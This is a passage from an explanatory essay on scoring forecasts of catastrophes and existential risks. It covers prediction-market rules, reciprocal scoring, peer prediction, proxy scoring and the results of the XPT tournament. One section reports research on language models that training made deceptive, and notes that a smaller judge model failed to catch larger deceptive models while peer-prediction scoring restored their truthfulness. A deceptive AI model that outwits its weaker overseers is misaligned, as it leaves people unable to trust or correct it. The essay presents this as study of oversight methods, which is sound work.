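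Polymarket also wiped the nuclear contract's page, although it keeps many older markets online. According to 404 Media, no record of the contract remains, so nobody can compare its prices with what happened. But Polymarket added more than a dozen contracts on the Iran conflict in the same week, according to Bloomberg Government's *War Bets Expand on Prediction Markets as DC Backlash Mounts* (2026). In June, *Ataque nuclear de Israel o nueva pandemia* (Anido, 2026) still listed an Israeli nuclear attack among the strangest bets on offer.

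US law has covered such contracts since 2010. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said it should stop markets that let people "profit from devastating events" (Commodity Futures Trading Commission [CFTC], 2026). On 4 December 2026 the CFTC, which regulates these markets, approved a rule that sets up a 90-day review for contracts on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming and unlawful activity. The rule contains no automatic ban, but the agency expects to reject nearly every contract that settles directly on war, terrorism or assassination, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The review applies only if settlement depends on the listed activity itself, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). A market on nuclear war is therefore unlikely to be allowed on a US-regulated exchange.

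Natural disasters aren't on the list, and the CFTC approved futures on catastrophe insurance as early as 1992. This distinction is sensible because traders can't cause hurricanes. Pandemics are harder to classify because a contract on any new pandemic would also pay a buyer who released an engineered virus, even though most buyers would have natural outbreaks in mind.

### Who keeps score, and when

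Even forecasters who don't care about money need someone to record their results, and a catastrophe can destroy the record as well as the reward. Suppose the risk of nuclear war over some period is 10 per cent, and the scorekeepers would survive a war half the time. Out of 100 possible histories, 5 contain a war and a surviving record, and 90 contain no war. War therefore appears in 5 of the 95 surviving records, or 5.3 per cent. The formula is the same as for discounted rewards, except that k is now the chance that the scorekeepers survive a war.

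A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated to the surviving records will understate the risk by almost half. For extinction, k is zero, so no surviving record contains the event, and the forecaster who gave the lowest probability always has the best score. Philosophers call this gap in the evidence an anthropic shadow. They disagree about whether survivors may treat their survival as evidence that the risk was low, and a score calculated only by survivors can't resolve that disagreement.

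A different bias appears when organisers score long-range questions early. A question about whether something will happen by 2100 can resolve before then only as yes. Suppose an organiser asks 1,000 such questions in 2026, each about a different survivable disaster with a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2100, spread evenly over the period. By 2036 about 14 will have resolved, all as yes. On those questions, a forecaster who always said 90 per cent will easily beat one who correctly said 10 per cent. The order will reverse only in 2100, when the remaining questions resolve.

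This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and an organiser can cause it unintentionally by scoring each question as soon as its answer is known. The remedy is to ask for the probability of the event by several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100, and to score all the forecasts for a date together once it has passed. A disaster that hasn't happened by 2030 then counts as a "no" for that date.

The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of disasters. Early scoring makes high forecasts of survivable disasters look better than they are, and the loss of records does the same for low forecasts of disasters that kill the scorekeepers. Early scoring can't favor high forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be alive to score a question that resolved yes.

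### Warnings that prevent the disaster

A good warning can look wrong afterwards if it leads people to prevent the disaster. People still argue about whether experts exaggerated the year 2000 computer bug or fixed it in time. Suppose a forecaster gives an epidemic a 20 per cent chance, and the government responds with measures that cut the chance to 2 per cent. The epidemic will probably not happen, and the forecaster will then score worse than a rival who said zero.

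The uneventful outcome is very weak evidence against the warning. The likelihood ratio is only 1.02 to 1 in favour of even a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1 per cent all along.

Sometimes no forecast can be right, because announcing it changes the risk. Suppose the government acts whenever the forecast is at least 10 per cent, and acting cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Any forecast of 10 per cent or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by saying exactly 10 per cent. That protects the public, but 10 per cent is not the forecaster's estimate of the risk with or without government action.

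The conditional forecasts that Karger and colleagues suggest, with and without each policy, remove this contradiction. The forecaster can give 20 per cent without the policy and 2 per cent with it, and the organiser scores only the forecast for whichever policy the government chooses. But if everyone knows that the government will act, the organiser will never score the forecast for inaction, and someone who wants action can raise it to 60 per cent without hurting their score. Conditional forecasts can also mislead an honest government. If it usually acts only after bad news, epidemics may be more common in the years when it acts, even though its measures work.

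Randomising the decision would fix both problems. If the government withheld the measures at random one time in 20, the organiser could multiply the scores for those cases by 20 and the rest by 20/19. Both forecasts would then count equally, and forecasters would get their best expected score by reporting what they believe in each. No government should leave its population unprotected against a deadly epidemic for the sake of a forecasting contest, but it could randomise which regions get a new monitoring system first when it can't install the system everywhere at once.

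Conditional forecasts also preserve some information when rewards lose value after a disaster. The discount multiplies the reported odds by k under both policies, so their ratio doesn't change. If k is 0.1, the forecaster's best reports are 2.4 per cent without the measures and 0.20 per cent with them. Both are far too low, but the ratio of their odds still correctly shows that the measures cut the odds of disaster about twelvefold. If nobody would survive to collect, both reports fall to zero and the ratio can't be recovered.

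## How can a forecast be scored if the answer comes too late?

An organiser who asks in 2026 about the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 may have to wait 74 years to score the forecasts. A question about what a rejected policy would have achieved never resolves. One way to avoid the wait is to score each forecast against other people's forecasts. The best-known such method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in its 2022 tournament on threats to human survival.

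### Predicting the other team

The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them at random into two teams that can't talk to each other. Both teams get the same questions, and each forecaster tries to predict the median of the other team's forecasts. After the deadline, the organiser pays each forecaster according to how close they came to the other team's median. The organiser can therefore score forecasts within days, even if the question is about 2100.

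Suppose the five members of one team put a risk at 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10 per cent. Their median is 1 per cent, so a member of the other team who said 1 per cent gets a perfect score, and one who said 3 per cent gets a penalty of 0.0004, the square of the 0.02 difference. If the person who said 10 per cent had said 90 instead, the median and everyone else's scores would have stayed the same.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another team's answer rather than for being right. If you think the other team is skilled and is trying to work out the truth, your best guess at their answer is usually your best guess at the truth. The difficulty is that they are also trying to guess your answer. This resembles the newspaper beauty contest to which John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose.

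### The argument for honesty

Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Agreement on any of the three numbers is what game theorists call an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing their answer alone. If Anna and Bob both say 0, for example, Charlie can win only by saying 0 too.

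Two assumptions rule out the lazy equilibria. The first is that Anna always does the serious work, and the others know that someone in the group will. The second is that everyone believes all who do the work will arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves, and the argument holds for any number of other forecasters.

But the proof holds only because the prize requires everyone to agree. In practice, organisers reward forecasters for being close to the other team's median, and one hard-working forecaster on a team of twelve can't move the median if her eleven teammates all say 0. The other team then does best to say 0 as well. Forecasters gain from working hard only if they expect most of the other team to do the same, so recruitment matters far more than the proof suggests.

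Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which each forecaster does some research and gets a noisy but unbiased estimate of the truth. The forecasters care partly about being right and partly about the prize. They report their own estimates, because each forecaster's estimate is also their best guess at what the others will say on average.

That result depends on the forecasters having no shared opinion before they start. Suppose instead that they all start from 100 million deaths. Anna's research points to 300 million, and she gives the two figures equal weight, so she believes 200 million. She expects the others' research to point to 200 million on average. But they will also give weight to the starting figure, so even if they are honest, she expects them to say about 150 million. If they expect the same of her, everyone moves further towards 100 million.

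Let w be the weight that forecasters give their own research, and m how much they care about the prize relative to the truth. In equilibrium, they move from the shared starting point towards their own research by a fraction

w/(1 + m(1 − w)).

An honest forecaster would move by w. With w at one half, Anna reports 167 million if she cares equally about the prize and the truth, and 117 million if she cares ten times as much about the prize. If everyone cares only about the prize, they all report 100 million and the organiser learns nothing from their research. Karger and colleagues suggest large prizes to encourage more effort, but when forecasters share a starting point, larger prizes also make them hide more of what they find.

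The ground rules are meant to limit these problems. The organiser should keep team membership secret so that friends on opposite teams can't coordinate, and require everyone to contribute visibly to their team's discussion so that nobody can leave the work to teammates. Using more than two teams makes collusion harder. The forecasters also need a reputation for accuracy, because if Anna thinks the other team consists of alarmists, her best strategy is to forecast as they would.

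### What the experiments tested

The first experiment used questions whose answers would be known within weeks, so that Karger and colleagues could check the forecasts. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, they gave five values, which they thought the outcome had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent chance of falling below.

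The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told 423 people that the five most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. They told another 428 that the prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. They told the remaining 433 that the winners would be chosen at random.

The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle forecast, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower scores are better. The median was −0.53 for people scored on actual outcomes, −0.52 for people scored against the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both did better than the control group. Those two groups also spent longer on the survey, with medians of 41 and 44 minutes compared with 37. The superforecasters scored −0.87.

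This is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that the two methods are equally good. The mean gain over the control group was 0.18 for scoring on outcomes and 0.12 for scoring against the panel, and the margin of error on the difference was about 0.13. The experiment also left out the mutual guessing that makes reciprocal scoring risky, because the superforecasters predicted the real outcomes, not the participants' answers. Lehmann (2024) makes this point in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such methods, and adds that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding.

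The experiment provides almost no evidence about small probabilities. The researchers asked for no probability below 5 per cent, and they scored the outer percentiles with a formula that discourages honest answers. They added up the squared distances between the outcome and all five numbers. Someone who believes there is a 5 per cent chance of fewer than 100 cases should give 100 as their 5th percentile, but under this formula they can expect a better score if they move it towards the middle. The group scored on outcomes did slightly better on this measure than the group scored against the panel, but that may be only because it gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

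In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would affect US deaths from Covid. This time each team predicted the other's estimates. The two teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, which fell to 0.74 for the 75th percentile and 0.60 for the 25th. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15 per cent.

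Nobody can check the policy estimates directly, but the teams also forecast total deaths if no new policy were adopted. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, but by the end of September the United States had already reported almost 317,000. Unless the two teams had very different medians, a forecaster who said 317,000 would have scored much worse than one who said 110,000.

Atanasov and colleagues ran a more relevant test in 2025, on low-probability events. According to Lehmann, they found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts made them significantly more accurate than offering no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as using the Brier score. That suggests the method can get people to think harder about small probabilities. It doesn't show what happens when one forecaster knows something the others don't.

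### A private warning

Suppose Nadia has evidence that the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next ten years is 5 per cent. She expects the other team, which hasn't seen this evidence, to say 0.1 per cent. The table shows how much less each report would earn her on average than the best one, if the organiser pays $100 per point. For the log version of reciprocal scoring, the organiser treats the other team's median as the true probability. The last two columns use Nadia's own belief of 5 per cent.

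| Nadia's report | Reciprocal scoring, squared | Reciprocal scoring, log | Actual outcome, Brier | Actual outcome, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $0 | $0 | $0.24 | $14.78 |
| 1 per cent | $0.01 | $0.67 | $0.16 | $4.13 |
| 5 per cent | $0.24 | $4.63 | $0 | $0 |

Reciprocal scoring rewards Nadia for hiding the most important thing she knows. The log score earlier gave forecasters a stronger reason to report small probabilities carefully, but here it gives her a stronger reason to match the other team's forecast. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other team has found the same evidence and will say 5 per cent, the report that maximises her expected score rises only to 0.59 per cent.

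Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. But if each has only a 1 per cent chance, the whole team will miss it 60 per cent of the time. Even with a 10 per cent chance each, only about five people would find it, and they would have to persuade at least 20 others before the median moved. A larger team doesn't help if the evidence is secret, or if it would be dangerous to share because it explains how to make a pathogen.

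The score depends only on how far apart the two teams' forecasts are, so a mistake they share doesn't affect it. If both teams say 0.1 per cent and the true probability is 5 per cent, both get a perfect score, and the organiser can't see the error either. Shared mistakes are likely when both teams have the same training and read the same few papers.

### Rewarding an unpopular answer

Economists have designed rewards that people can earn even when they expect most others to disagree with them. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organiser asks people what evidence they have seen, turns each answer into a forecast of what another person will say, and scores that forecast.

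Suppose one laboratory in ten is dangerous. An inspector finds alarming evidence in 80 per cent of dangerous laboratories and 10 per cent of safe ones. Two inspectors visit the same laboratory separately. An inspector who finds alarming evidence should think there is a 47 per cent chance that the laboratory is dangerous. That inspector should also think there is a 43 per cent chance that the other inspector was alarmed, compared with only 12 per cent for an inspector who finds reassuring evidence.

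If the organiser paid the inspectors for agreeing, an alarmed inspector would say "reassuring", because the other one probably will. Peer prediction fixes this by treating each answer as a forecast of the chance that the other inspector will say "alarming". An answer of "alarming" counts as a forecast of 43 per cent, and "reassuring" as a forecast of 12 per cent. Under the Brier score, an alarmed inspector expects a penalty of 0.245 for telling the truth and 0.343 for lying, provided that the other inspector is honest.

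However, both inspectors could reduce their penalties by always saying "reassuring". Each would then get 0.014, compared with an average of 0.127 if both were honest. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game many times and soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. Workers who received a flat fee told the truth more often. But honesty took no effort in this game, and a flat fee gives people no reason to research a difficult question.

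Peer prediction also requires the inspectors to agree on all the probabilities in the example, and the organiser to know them. One person's evidence must help predict what another will report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes a proposed grading scheme that failed because it scored each grader against a number unrelated to the grader's own evidence. Nadia has a similar problem if she is sure that nobody else could have seen similar evidence.

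The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need for the organiser to know the probabilities. It asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People earn a separate score for the accuracy of their own prediction. The first score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group expected.

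Suppose many inspectors visit the same laboratory. If it is dangerous, 80 per cent of them will find alarming evidence, but on average they will predict that only 33 per cent will. Inspectors who answer "alarming" then earn 0.88 points, and those who answer "reassuring" lose 1.14. If the laboratory is safe, those who answer "alarming" lose 0.29 points and those who answer "reassuring" earn 0.06. An inspector who finds alarming evidence doesn't know whether the laboratory is dangerous, but can expect to gain 0.26 points by telling the truth and lose 0.50 by lying.

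This works only if the inspectors start with the same beliefs about how common danger is and how to read the evidence. Lehmann notes that in published data people's starting beliefs often differ widely. The method also needs a list of possible answers, so an organiser who wants a tail probability has to offer ranges such as "0.1 to 1 per cent". Most experiments on the method have told participants only that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining how. In one, people said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings when nothing depended on the answer, and 47 per cent when researchers told them that honesty would maximise their reward. People who actually had to donate gave 44 per cent. Being told this clearly affected people's answers, but it would have done so whatever formula the researchers used to calculate the rewards.

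### Scoring against a stand-in

A proxy score uses an estimate of the probability in place of the outcome. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) shows that squared distance from a proxy gives a proper score exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability, even if it is wrong on a particular question. If the true risk is 1 per cent and the proxy is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, a forecaster's best report is 1 per cent, but if the proxy is equally likely to be 0 or 1 per cent, the best report is 0.5 per cent. Forecasters who are scored against a crowd's estimate therefore do best by reporting their own beliefs only if they think the crowd is right on average, and Nadia doesn't think so.

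Himmelstein (2021) proposes using each forecaster's expected Brier score if the crowd's forecast were the true probability. For a yes-or-no question, this equals the squared distance from the crowd's forecast plus a term that is the same for everyone, so it ranks forecasters in the same order as squared distance alone.

Witkowski and colleagues tested their method on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, answered by 426 forecasters. It predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes. Their proxy was the average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1 by the formula

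x²/(x² + (1 − x)²),

where x is the average. This adjustment had worked well on the project's earlier questions, but it is drastic in the tail. It turns an average of 5 per cent into 0.28 per cent, and an average of 1 per cent into about 0.01 per cent. If a crowd correctly put a risk at 1 per cent, this proxy would give the best score to someone who said 1 in 10,000.

Surrogate scoring rules, which Liu, Wang and Chen introduced in 2020, use a noisy report of the outcome and correct the score for the report's error rate. The correction is fragile when disasters are rare. If a disaster happens in one case in 1,000, and the report wrongly announces a disaster in 1 per cent of the other cases, about ten out of every eleven announced disasters are false. A small mistake about the error rate would then outweigh the effect of the real disasters on the score.

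### Markets that settle themselves

All these methods keep forecasters from responding to each other. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let them take turns instead. Each person sees all the earlier forecasts and then makes one of their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The organiser uses the final forecast, r, in place of the outcome, and pays someone who moved the market from p to p′

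r ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end for the final forecast to be a fair test of their own forecasts.

Suppose Nadia finds the market at 0.1 per cent and moves it to 5 per cent. She earns 0.148 points if it closes at 5 per cent, loses 0.046 if it falls back to 0.1 per cent, and breaks even if it closes at about 1.3 per cent. Unlike the other team in reciprocal scoring, later traders can see her forecast and learn from it. If they trust it, she should expect the final forecast to equal her own belief on average, so she can expect to gain points by reporting that belief honestly. If they dismiss it as a mistake, she loses points.

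The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that everyone can infer the evidence behind each forecast, and that traders' evidence is independent given whether the event will happen. But the market avoids one weakness of peer prediction, because traders who all repeat the same number never improve the forecast and so earn nothing.

Nadia's honesty also depends on having enough later traders with fresh evidence. Otherwise she could gain by misleading the person who makes the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for the number needed. If traders' evidence is as informative as the inspectors' was, 23 later traders guarantee that Nadia's expectation of the final forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of her own belief. If the evidence looks alarming 60 per cent of the time before a disaster and 46 per cent of the time otherwise,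 the same guarantee requires about 540 traders. Evidence about unprecedented catastrophes is probably closer to the second kind. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments, and they warn in a footnote that tail probabilities may be hard to elicit when the outcome has a fat tail.

### AI models as the peers

AI models could act as the other team at very little cost, and researchers have started to use related methods to train them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. If seeing the first answer raises the second model's probability for the third's answer from 20 to 50 per cent, the first model earns ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 points.

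Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction scores to train a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. It recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. The more common approach, in which one model judges another's answers, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues also prove that peer prediction doesn't require the models to share the same starting beliefs if there are enough of them and their beliefs vary in the same way.

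These results come from questions that already have correct answers, so they don't show that the method would produce good probabilities for future events, let alone catastrophes. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that models' reports are independent given the truth because the models run separately, which seems too optimistic. Two copies of the same model can make the same mistake on different computers, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If they all underestimate a risk for the same reason, adding more models makes the agreement look stronger without making the estimate more accurate.

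Using AI models to score human forecasters would create another problem. A contestant could earn an excellent score without doing any research by asking the same models for their forecasts and submitting the median. Nadia would gain no more from her evidence than before.

### A second-best check

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. They call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure and say researchers should trust it only where it has proved useful, for instance by reducing random variation between forecasts or by predicting outcomes that people can check. They propose pairing every long-range question about the world with one about the other team's forecast. Researchers could then see how closely the two kinds of answer match on questions that resolve soon, and how quickly the match weakens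 on questions about the more distant future.

They also expect people to take a question about 2040 more seriously if they will get a score tomorrow. Lehmann describes an experiment that gives this some support. Participants had to work out which of two boxes an experimenter had chosen, and could do extra tasks to get more information. They did the most extra work when the reward depended on the true answer, less when it depended on other participants' choices, and least when they received a flat fee. Even so, Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is too weak to recommend any of them for practical use yet.

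The plan to validate reciprocal scoring makes sense for questions about elections or oil prices. It is much less useful for rare events, because even under the log score it takes about 1,100 independent questions to tell a correct forecast of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Researchers could show that two teams usually forecast accurately on ordinary questions and still not know whether both would miss a 5 per cent risk of a pandemic.

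An organiser can at least avoid losing Nadia's warning by asking for both her own forecast and her prediction of the other team's, as Karger and colleagues suggest. Only her prediction of the other team's forecast can earn her a quick reward, so the organiser has to rely on her honesty for her own. But she no longer has to give up money to report what she believes. She can enter 5 per cent as her own forecast and 0.1 per cent as her prediction of the other team's, and the organiser can ask her to explain the gap.

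## What have existential-risk tournaments found, and do near-term questions help?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on threats to human survival, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's posts differ on the exact split. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams gives the reverse. Williams is probably right, because 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, which would be surprising if there had been only 80 and a fifth of them had dropped out.

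### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis that relies on the tournament's forecasts. Every participant answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100, as well as a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction from AI included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

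Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online teams and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted on the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash.

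Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, explained in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that payments for accuracy depended on the date in the question. The institute set money aside to reward accuracy on shorter-run questions in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. For longer-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which paid people for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters and experts. Nobody was paid for their own long-run probabilities. This removed the financial reason to hide an unusual belief, but it also left the tournament's best-known forecasts without a financial incentive for accuracy.

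The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, mostly from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and Hadshar. For a particular man-made risk, "experts" means experts on that risk.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Extinction from any cause | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent |
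| Extinction from AI | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074 per cent | 0.55 per cent |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004 per cent | 0.004 per cent |

The experts' median probability was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction from AI and seven times for extinction from nuclear war, but the groups agreed on natural causes such as asteroids. Karger takes this agreement as a sign that experts don't simply exaggerate every small probability. The agreement is weak evidence, because scientists have published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and two groups that looked up the same figure would agree even if both were bad at judging small probabilities.

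The superforecasters also thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* helped inspire the tournament, ranked the two the other way, putting the existential risk from engineered pandemics at more than 30 times the risk from nuclear war. Ord's definition of existential risk is broader than extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

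Medians don't show how much individual forecasters disagreed. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calculated that, leaving out seven people, the XPT forecasts of extinction caused by AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. The average of those forecasts must be at least 1.8 per cent, even if everyone below the 95th percentile said zero. A planner who weights forecasters equally should use the average, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability of extinction.

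### Four months of argument

Few people changed their minds. Between the first and last stages, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent, and the experts' fell from 6 to 3 per cent. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris against reading much into the change, partly because the significance test treats the forecasts as independent. Another problem is that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their minds much anyway.

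Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians who updated methodically on each clue. They think participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when the risk of being proved wrong was more distant.

But persistent disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was closed-minded, because Bayesians who start from different odds can disagree for a long time. Suppose a new fact doubles everyone's odds of human extinction from AI. The median expert's estimate rises from 3 to 5.8 per cent and the median superforecaster's from 0.38 to 0.76 per cent, so the expert's estimate is still almost eight times as high.

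Karger and colleagues have better evidence in the pattern of the forecasts. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run, which suggests a bias. They also gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. That could also reflect bias, but we would expect the same pattern from someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable.

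### Why good predictors of other people gave lower estimates

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for all AI experts. If skill at predicting other forecasters reflects good judgement in general, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with this skill are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that extends to 2100.

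Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so their advantage may just come from knowing how the others think.

The link could also come from the way predictions are scored. Suppose people tend to assume that others share their views, and the organiser penalises each prediction by its squared distance from the experts' median. Someone who believes the risk is 22 per cent, and expects the experts to agree, misses their median of 3 per cent by 19 points and gets a penalty of 0.036. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million misses by only three points and gets a penalty of 0.0009. People with low estimates would then tend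 to get better reciprocal scores whatever the true risk was. The overestimates that Karger and colleagues found among the most worried participants fit this explanation well.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of 172 questions. (The 172 presumably counts each date in a question separately.) It reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

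Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
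| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives these four results a probability about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the results were independent, but rapid progress in language models probably explains all four. If the four together count only as much as one typical question, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

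The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but that may depend on how many questions the organisers asked about each subject.

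Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecast of no change does well on such questions for the same reason that Dan, who answered 0.1 per cent to every question, won the earlier imaginary tournament whenever none of the disasters happened. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

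The institute wanted to know whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations for the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Skill may still matter for judging long-term risks despite this result, because scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which weakens any correlation. If true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with risk estimates, but luck caused three-quarters of the variation in scores, the expected correlation would be 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that researchers could reliably distinguish from zero with 169 people. Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he expected a muddled result. When he and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups gave similar short-run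 forecasts, so the outcomes could hardly show which group was right.

### What 2030 can settle

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including the first one about extinction. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by then was 0.0001 per cent, and the experts' was 0.02 per cent. Although the experts' number is 200 times as high, we will learn almost nothing from the result about which group was right. If humans are still alive, the superforecasters' log score will be better by about 0.0002 and their Brier score by about 0.00000004. Someone who previously thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by 50.005 per cent to 49.995.

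Waiting until 2100 would hardly help us judge whether the superforecasters or the experts gave the better forecast of extinction from AI. The superforecasters put the probability by that date at 0.38 per cent and the experts at 3 per cent. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.03 to 1.

Other questions will better distinguish the two groups, such as whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. Even a no would separate the groups' log scores about 400 times as much as the answer on extinction.

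But someone who correctly predicts when AGI will arrive may still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. A near-term question is useful for judging a distant risk only if people disagree about its answer and would change their estimate of the risk when they learned it. Morris, writing about the institute's plans after the tournament, admits that many XPT questions did not meet the first condition. Experts and superforecasters often expected the same short-run results while disagreeing strongly about the risks those results were supposed to predict.

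### Looking for questions that would change people's minds

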